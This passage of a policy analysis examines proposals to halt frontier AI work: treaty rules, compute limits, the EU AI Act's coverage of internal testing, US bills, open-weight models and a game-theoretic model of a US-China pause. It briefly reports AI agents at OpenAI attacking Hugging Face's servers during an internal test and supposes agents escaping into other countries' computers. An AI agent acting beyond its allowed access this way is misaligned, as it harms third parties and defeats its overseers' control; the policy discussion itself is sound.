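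The draft treaty therefore has a category of controlled research, which people may do under supervision. If governments put most borderline work in this category instead of banning it, they would preserve more safety research, but inspectors would have far more to check and more chances to miss something.

### What each kind of rule would cost

| Rule | What it could miss | Cost to science | Cost to civil liberty |
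| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ban on named research | New methods and small secret experiments | Loss of safety work near the boundary | Limits on publication, monitoring of researchers |
| Compute limit | Better methods and data | High only for work that needs large models | Small at first, larger if it reaches home computers |
| Licensing | Developers who never apply | Delays and paperwork | Officials could favour or punish applicants |
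| Limits on automated research | Work by people, or on hidden chips | Weaker tools for other scientists | Screening of users' conversations |

A ban on named research topics would affect scientists most directly. They might need approval before starting a project and again before publishing it, and might have to work on computers that inspectors can monitor. A badly drafted law could also cover people whom nobody meant to regulate. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) argues that this has already happened in Europe, where academics who publish models or code with their papers may face the same duties as Meta or Google. Academics have much less time and money to meet those duties, and the consequences of failing to comply would be more serious under a ban backed by prison sentences.

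Licensing avoids some of the boundary problem because officials can judge each training run separately, but this also gives them a lot of discretion. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a security risk after the company refused to allow certain uses of its models. A government that could also withhold a licence would have much more power over a company that displeased it.

Limits on automated research could be fairly mild. Amodei's proposed waiting period before a company uses a new model in its research would affect only a few companies. Scher's options go further. Governments could cap computer code at 5% of a model's training data to make the model bad at AI research, but this would also make it a poor programming assistant for everyone else. They could also require software to screen every request to a model. Scher expects fewer objections to monitoring AI systems than to monitoring people,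 but screening requests would also monitor the people who send them.

Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse such powers, but argue that the present course is worse because superintelligence might give between one and ten people unrivalled power. Those people would gain that power only if they could control the superintelligence, which Scher and colleagues think is unlikely with current methods. They can still argue that surveillance is better than extinction, but someone who considers extinction very unlikely has less reason to accept decades of surveillance.

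For a halt of a year or two, a compute limit with inspectors at the largest companies would probably achieve most of what a wider ban could, with much less burden on everyone else. The case for restricting research itself becomes strong only if the halt has to last much longer.

### Does European law cover tests inside a company?

No major law now halts AI research. The European Union's AI Act does require developers of powerful models to address risks such as cyberattacks and loss of control, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. The Act uses a compute threshold, currently 10²⁵ operations, to identify these models. The law firm WilmerHale (2025) explains that a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold, and that the Commission can change the figure as technology advances.

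It is less clear whether the Act covers what companies do before they sell a model. According to the text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the Act exempts "any research, testing or development activity" before a model goes on the market or into service, except testing in real-world conditions. It also exempts models built and used solely for scientific research.

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test. Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, reports that lawyers think the exemption places such testing outside the Act. Arguably, agents inside another company's servers are in real-world conditions, whatever their developer intended. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute told MLex (2026), a regulatory news service, that the Act cannot leave a "regulatory black hole" when an experimental agent escapes. But OpenAI could answer that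 it never chose to run a real-world test.

The other reply, which Pistillo (2025) makes in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, is that a company puts a model into service when its own staff start using it. The Act defines putting a system into service to include supplying it for the company's "own use in the Union". If a company builds a model into such a system, an explanatory passage in the Act treats the model as if it were on the market. On this reading, the exemption for science doesn't keep the model outside the Act, because it covers only models with no other purpose. Research aimed at products also loses its protection once the model is in service.

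Pistillo calls the question open, and the argument has weak points. Much of the internal use happens in the United States, not "in the Union". The same explanatory passage excludes models used for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product and do not affect people's rights, though an AI company could hardly claim this exclusion for a model that helps build its next product.

Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, asks whether the Act applies to models that are never released, like the internal one involved in the Hugging Face attack. If it doesn't, a company could avoid the Act's duties by never releasing its most dangerous models.

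The Commission told MLex that internal use might count as placing a model on the market, and that it would judge each case separately. Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, replied that this was "not enough for legal certainty". He thinks the Act would need updating if the exemption turned out to be broad.

A formal case may soon test this. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on 6 December that the Commission was preparing investigations of both companies and could open them in December or January. The Commission could fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales, or about $1.5 billion for OpenAI at its current rate of sales. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can also restrict a model's access to the market, but Barry Scannell,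 a technology lawyer, told MLex that it cannot. Even if it can, keeping a model off the market would do little to limit a company's internal research.

California's 2025 law, SB 53, is clearer about internal use. It requires large developers to assess and manage catastrophic risks from using frontier models internally, as Pistillo notes, but it does not require them to stop using the models this way.

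### The bills in Congress

Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed two ways to halt AI development. One, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which he drafted in March, would stop the construction of new data centres until Congress passed a law to protect the public from AI. Inspectors could easily check for new construction, and nobody would have to define dangerous research. But companies could continue to train models in their existing data centres, and better methods would let them do more with the same chips. The idea has some appeal across party lines. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) notes that Steve Bannon, once President Trump's chief strategist, also opposes data centres.

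In September Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a much broader bill. It would permanently ban superintelligence and pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules. Developers would then need approval before deploying an advanced system. Penalties would include up to 20 years in prison in some cases (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*).

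The scope of a halt would depend largely on how it defines superintelligence. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary from Sanders's Senate office, defines it to include any system that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. If this means the performance of an ordinary office worker, the ban might already cover models on sale. If it means the performance of the best experts in every field, a company could get very close to superintelligence before the permanent ban applied, though the temporary pause would stop it sooner. The definition also includes systems able to plan and carry out the overthrow of the US government, an ability nobody can safely test directly.

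Several employees of AI companies, including a safety researcher at OpenAI, endorsed the bill. Cappelletti thinks it is unlikely to pass a Republican Congress that has struggled to agree on far milder rules, and Trump has resisted calls for more oversight.

### What nobody can take back

Even a treaty that every country obeyed would leave people with the open-weight models they had already downloaded. If 100,000 people have a copy of a model and 99.9% of them delete it, 100 copies remain, and each owner can make more. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, which took about five times the treaty's computing limit to train, runs on a single large chip, so inspectors could not realistically find every computer that runs it.

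People can also improve these models, as Cursor did to build its programming agent, so a halt would not freeze capabilities exactly where they are, even if nobody trained another model from scratch.

A halt could still keep the most capable models out of public hands, since companies hold their weights privately. Scher thinks companies' unpublished methods may be several months ahead of what the open-source community knows. Better security could keep ordinary thieves from closing that gap, but Scher doubts that a company could keep out a determined state.

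Scher and colleagues wanted a halt to begin before anyone had trained models that could do a large part of AI research, because once such models existed, governments would have to control how people use models as well as how they train them. Agents at OpenAI and Anthropic already do some of this research. If a developer released the weights of a model that could do most of it, governments could no longer keep that model from anyone with enough chips to run it.

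## Would restraint in one country hand the lead to another?

If the leading country alone stopped its AI research, it would eventually lose its lead. It could probably stop for longer than the size of its lead suggests, because a country that is behind learns a lot from the one in front. If the United States and China both stopped, neither would fall behind, but each would have to be able to catch any cheating by the other in time, and this gets harder the longer they wait.

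### What Washington fears

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September 2026 that if China pulled away in AI, "nothing else would matter". He added that "there is no day after tomorrow" if China wins (*Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win*, 2026). President Trump also sees AI mainly as a contest with China, and *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) reports that he rejected the AI leaders' calls to slow down.

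The argument behind these remarks is that AI may determine which country is stronger economically and militarily. Because AI now helps build better AI, a country that loses the lead for a few months might never regain it. If the United States held back and China carried on, dangerous AI would still be built, but by China. David Sacks, who dared Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without waiting for the government, estimated in 2025 that China was three to six months behind. On that estimate, even a six-month pause looks risky for the American lead.

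Dario Amodei accepts much of this. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) quotes his September essay, where he agrees with Bessent that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger. Amodei expects Chinese projects to take risks with control of AI that US companies avoid. Even if nothing went wrong, he thinks China could use its lead to dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones. He therefore wants democracies to slow down by no more than the size of their lead. In an earlier interview with ChinaTalk, he called the argument that China would "just jump ahead" if America slowed down "absolutely correct".

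Amodei's version leaves room for a real slowdown, but its length depends on a lead that nobody can measure well.

### How far behind is China?

Most estimates put the best Chinese models a few months behind the best American ones. The AI Futures Project assumes an American lead of four to eight months. These figures are judgements, and they are harder to make now that US companies do not release their strongest models.

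The gap in compute is much wider. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) put the US share of compute at 77% and China's at 12%, a ratio of about 6 to 1. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* gives 10 to 1, and Parrack's *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (2026) gives 9 to 1. These estimates may not measure the same things, so comparing them doesn't show whether the gap is growing.

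Export controls are one reason for the difference. Since 2022 the United States has restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. It has sometimes relaxed the rules, as in December 2025, when Trump said Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to China if the US government received a quarter of the revenue. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) expected the controls to widen the gap between the two countries' models. Estimates since then show no clear widening, though they are too rough to rule out a small one.

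Anthropic supports the controls, arguing that the countries that build the most capable AI will shape the rules for its use. The controls would also help Anthropic against its Chinese competitors.

A lead in frontier models may matter less than Bessent assumes. JPMorganChase describes a Chinese strategy of spreading cheap, "good enough" open-source models through factories, services and foreign markets, on the theory that wide use will matter more than having the best model. Chinese companies already publish the strongest open-weight models, and customers could turn to them if US companies held back products. Bauschard says drones also require minerals, factories, energy and engineers, so a country could have the best model and still lose a war.

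Chinese leaders have said they want AI to be safe, but not that they would slow it down. In September President Xi Jinping said that AI must develop under human control, according to Naharnet's *China, US to open AI 'communication channel' after summit* (2026). A government could believe that and still develop AI as fast as possible. The Chinese company Zhipu went further in 2024, when it joined Western companies in promising not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the model's severe risks below set limits. But each company sets its own limits, a weakness shared by the promises Anthropic and OpenAI later loosened.

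### How long could the leader stop alone?

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a leading country and a follower six months behind. The follower does its own research and also picks up methods from the leader, for example through publications, copying or theft. Gan calls this second channel diffusion.

An invented example shows why diffusion matters. Suppose the leader is 60 points ahead on a capability scale, and each month the follower gains 2 points from its own research and closes a tenth of the remaining gap by copying. If the leader stops, the follower gains 8 points a month at first, but it has less to copy as the gap shrinks. Once the gap is 20 points, it gains only 4 points a month. It therefore takes 13.9 months to catch up, rather than the 7.5 months its initial pace would suggest.

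The general formula is *T* = ln(1 + *δG*/*a*)/*δ*, where *G* is the gap, *a* is the follower's own monthly progress and *δ* is the share of the gap it closes each month by copying.

In Gan's main case, the follower initially gets 81% of its progress from the leader and needs 12 months to catch up. A leader could therefore stop for about twice as long as Amodei's rule suggests. However, Gan inferred the 81% from the six-month lead and the 12-month catch-up time, both taken from the AI Futures Project. If the follower relied more on its own research, the leader would have less time.

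In this model, a 12-month pause by the leader alone, spent on safety research, cuts the chance of a catastrophe from either country's AI from 80% to 29%. If both countries pause for 12 months, it falls to 27%. But the leader would restart with no lead, and the 29% figure holds only if the danger ends once the first country reaches AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. If the other country's AI remains dangerous until it also reaches that level, the leader's pause lowers the risk only from 99% to 94%.

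#### Slowing down without stopping

A leader that slows down stays ahead as long as its research moves at least as fast as the follower's own. By Gan's numbers, this requires only about 0.9% of the leader's compute. But the follower gets closer, so the leader has less time to react if something goes wrong.

The timing of the leader's slowdown also matters. One rule in the model requires researchers to use AI models that are some months old, much like Amodei's proposed wait before a company uses a new model in its research. This lowers the risk from the leader's own AI from 75% to 68%. But if the follower is racing, the rule raises the total risk from 80% to 87%, because it slows the leader most near the end, when AI is most dangerous, and the follower can then draw close. If the leader instead keeps a steady limit, using 5% of its compute for capabilities research and 25% for safety throughout,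 the total risk falls to 41%.

The leader can also gain time by slowing the follower. Halving the growth of the follower's research capacity, a rough stand-in for chip controls, adds 1.3 months to the catch-up time. Halving diffusion, which would take much better security, adds 2.9 months. These results suggest that chip controls are worth much less if the follower can copy the leader's methods, but they aren't a reason to drop the controls, because Gan doesn't compare what the two measures would cost.

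### Plan A and the shrinking time to respond

A pause by both countries could last much longer than 12 months. Gan's main test case is Plan A, a scenario from the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* in which the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence. They pause in 2035, when AI has reached the level of top human experts, and restart in 2040. During the pause, inspectors count chips and audit data centres, and companies train models only in audited ones. Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) call the plan a recommendation, not a prediction. They expect superintelligence in 2030 if governments don't take such decisive action.

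While both countries keep to the pause, the capability gap between them stays the same, but both continue installing chips, which they can use to serve customers. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months and that quadrupling compute doubles research speed, so each country's potential research speed doubles every year. A follower that starts cheating late in the pause therefore needs less time to catch up than one that starts early.

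The table continues the invented example. The leader is still 60 points ahead. It needs four months to discover that the follower is cheating, then two more to restart its own research. Once the follower starts cheating, its own research runs at a steady speed, which keeps the arithmetic simple.

| When the follower starts cheating | Its own research, points a month | Time to overtake | Time left after the leader restarts |
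| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start of the pause | 2 | 13.9 months | 7.9 months |
| After one year | 4 | 9.2 months | 3.2 months |
| After two years | 8 | 5.6 months | None, 0.4 months too late |

In Gan's fuller calculation, the time a secret project would need to take the lead falls from 12 months at the start of a pause to 8.6 months after one year and 5.7 after two. Detecting the project and restarting the paused work must together take less time than that, unless the pause is due to end first. Inspectors who take ten months to find a secret project would be just in time at the start of the pause but too late a year into it.

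#### How much inspection would be enough?

Gan then asks whether both countries would pay for the necessary inspections. In the example, a pause by both is worth 2.5 to each country and a race is worth 1.0. If one country cheats and its rival keeps waiting, the cheater gets 3.2 and the rival gets 0.6. If inspectors catch the cheating in time, the rival restarts and both countries race again.

Cheating stops being attractive once the chance of getting caught in time reaches 32%, because its expected payoff is then about 2.5 (32% of 1.0 plus 68% of 3.2). Inspections don't have to be near-perfect to deter cheating. But at that detection rate, a government that cheated anyway would succeed about two times in three, which may be more risk than its rival could accept.

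As the time to respond shrinks, inspectors have to search harder to keep the same 32% chance. Under Gan's assumptions, inspections lower each country's payoff by 0.86 at the start of the pause, 1.20 after a year and 1.80 after two years. Before subtracting that loss, pausing together is worth only 1.5 more than racing, so from about month 19 the countries would rather race than accept inspections. If the loss were half as large, the agreement could last until about month 32, and if it were twice as large, the agreement could never start. A two-month delay in restarting would bring the end forward to month 11.

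#### When would a country restart?

The threat to restart works only if a country would carry it out. In the example, the country would restart, since racing is worth 1.0 and waiting is worth 0.6. More generally, restarting makes sense when the influence a country would win back is worth more than the extra cost and danger of a race.

A threat to restart may not be believable if a race is too dangerous. If governments believed that a race carried an 80% chance of catastrophe, the leader would rather stay paused than restart, so the follower could cheat without fearing that the leader would restart. In this version, the threat becomes believable after about six months of safety research have made a race survivable enough, and the agreement then holds only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. This is a problem for supporters of a pause, because convincing governments that a race is more dangerous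 also weakens the threat that holds the pause together.

#### What this means for Plan A

Plan A's pause would last five years, far longer than Gan's agreement lasts in the main case. The exact dates mean little, because Gan chose the payoffs and the price of inspection for illustration. In the model, overtaking the paused leader also counts as a decisive victory, but with Gan's numbers, a follower that cheated from the first day and met no response for three years would still lose the final race once the leader restarted. The follower would gain only if it could use its temporary lead, for instance to attack the other country's computers.

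The general problem comes from growing compute, regardless of those choices, so the countries could also limit how many new chips they install. When Gan makes compute double every three months instead of six, the agreement ends at month 11 instead of month 19, and slower growth would make it last longer. The countries could also commit to equal safety research, which makes cooperation more valuable and extends the agreement to about month 25.

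Plan A would also make all AI research public and let dozens of companies catch up with the leaders. This might make secret work easier to notice, but it would remove the gap that gives the leader time to respond. In Gan's analysis, the leader has only 4.4 months instead of 12 if the follower is six months behind but has equal compute. If the two countries were equally capable, one that cheated would be ahead immediately. An agreement could then work only if the cheating country needed a lead of about seven months or more to do decisive harm.

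### What the two governments have agreed

Diplomacy in 2026 has not come close to Plan A. In May, during Trump's visit to Beijing, Bessent said the two countries would work out a protocol to keep powerful models away from non-state groups. Before Xi's visit to Washington in September, officials met in New York to discuss sharing information about AI risks and giving early warnings, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*.

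On 25 September the White House announced a regular dialogue on AI and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents, and China confirmed both the next day. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) compares the channel to a nuclear hotline. ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026) reports that the two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) note in *Before the first AI crisis* that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement.

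In October, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent criticised "alarmism" about AI but conceded that more cooperation with China was desirable (International Business Times' *Treasury Secretary Bessent Seeks To Calm AI Concerns* (2026)). A month later, he said the US-China dialogue would let the two governments compare how they test advanced models before release. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) adds that the dialogue includes no commitment to slow development.

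The announcements do not limit training, provide for inspections, define an incident or set a deadline for reporting one. If American AI agents escaped into Chinese computers, the channel could help Washington explain that it was an accident. But a pause would require each government to find out whether the other was secretly training a more capable model, and the channel would not help with that.

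Such a channel could still be a first step. Washington and Moscow opened their hotline in August 1963, the month they signed the partial nuclear test ban. The hotline probably didn't cause the treaty, since both followed the Cuban missile crisis.

### Does racing protect the lead?

One reply to Bessent is that both countries would suffer if AI escaped human control. Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* argues that such a failure would also harm countries outside Amodei's coalition, and that nobody can check compliance without access to the places where the risks are. But a shared danger encourages restraint only if both governments believe in it. Trump has repeatedly dismissed the idea that AI could threaten humanity, which gives Chinese leaders good reason to expect the United States to keep racing.

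Anthropic thinks safety talks are more likely to succeed if the United States is ahead. Gan's model partly supports this, because a wider gap gives the leader more time to respond to cheating. But a follower that expects to lose the race expects less influence under an agreement, so it gains less from cooperating. In the model, raising the leader's expected share of control over AI from 50% to 55% makes the agreement end at month 11 instead of month 19.

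Parrack, who works for the research group Forethought, argues that racing may not speed companies up. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have delayed OpenAI by weeks or months, and the company has had to warn more than 100 organisations about its agents' activity. Parrack adds that a lead of a few months is worth little if China can steal a model's weights overnight, and that a slower pace would give companies time to improve their security.

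Slowing down would improve a company's security only if its managers spent the extra time on it. Some of OpenAI's setbacks would also have been smaller with better safeguards, even at the same speed.

Parrack's other argument is that the United States has more compute. A leading US company has about 3.5 times as much as its Chinese counterpart, which might make the US company's research 1.9 times as fast. If the Chinese company used half its compute for research, the US company could match that amount with a seventh of its own. Even if the two countries' models were equally good, the United States could run about nine times as many copies for economic or military use.

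This is a strong reply to the claim that any slowdown would be fatal, but it assumes that the advantage in compute will last. Export controls could fail, or China could combine its companies' chips in one project while US companies kept duplicating one another's work. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* criticises Washington's belief that it can lock in its lead through chip design, cloud computing and frontier research.

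AI companies also have an interest in making the race sound urgent. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how companies use the threat from China to argue for lighter regulation, military contracts and other policies that suit them. Some of them may be sincere, and China could be a serious rival whatever their motives. But claims about the size of the lead deserve more caution when they come from people who stand to gain from them.

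Bauschard thinks an overwhelming American lead could be dangerous. If China's leaders believed US companies were about to build AI that would make the lead permanent, they might act first, perhaps by attacking Taiwan or disrupting American AI projects. A conflict over Taiwan would also hurt the United States, because TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes most of the advanced chips American AI companies use. Washington could feel the same fear if it slowed down and saw that China was about to overtake it. A slowdown would therefore be safer if each government could see how far along the other was, which neither the dialogue nor the hotline yet allows.
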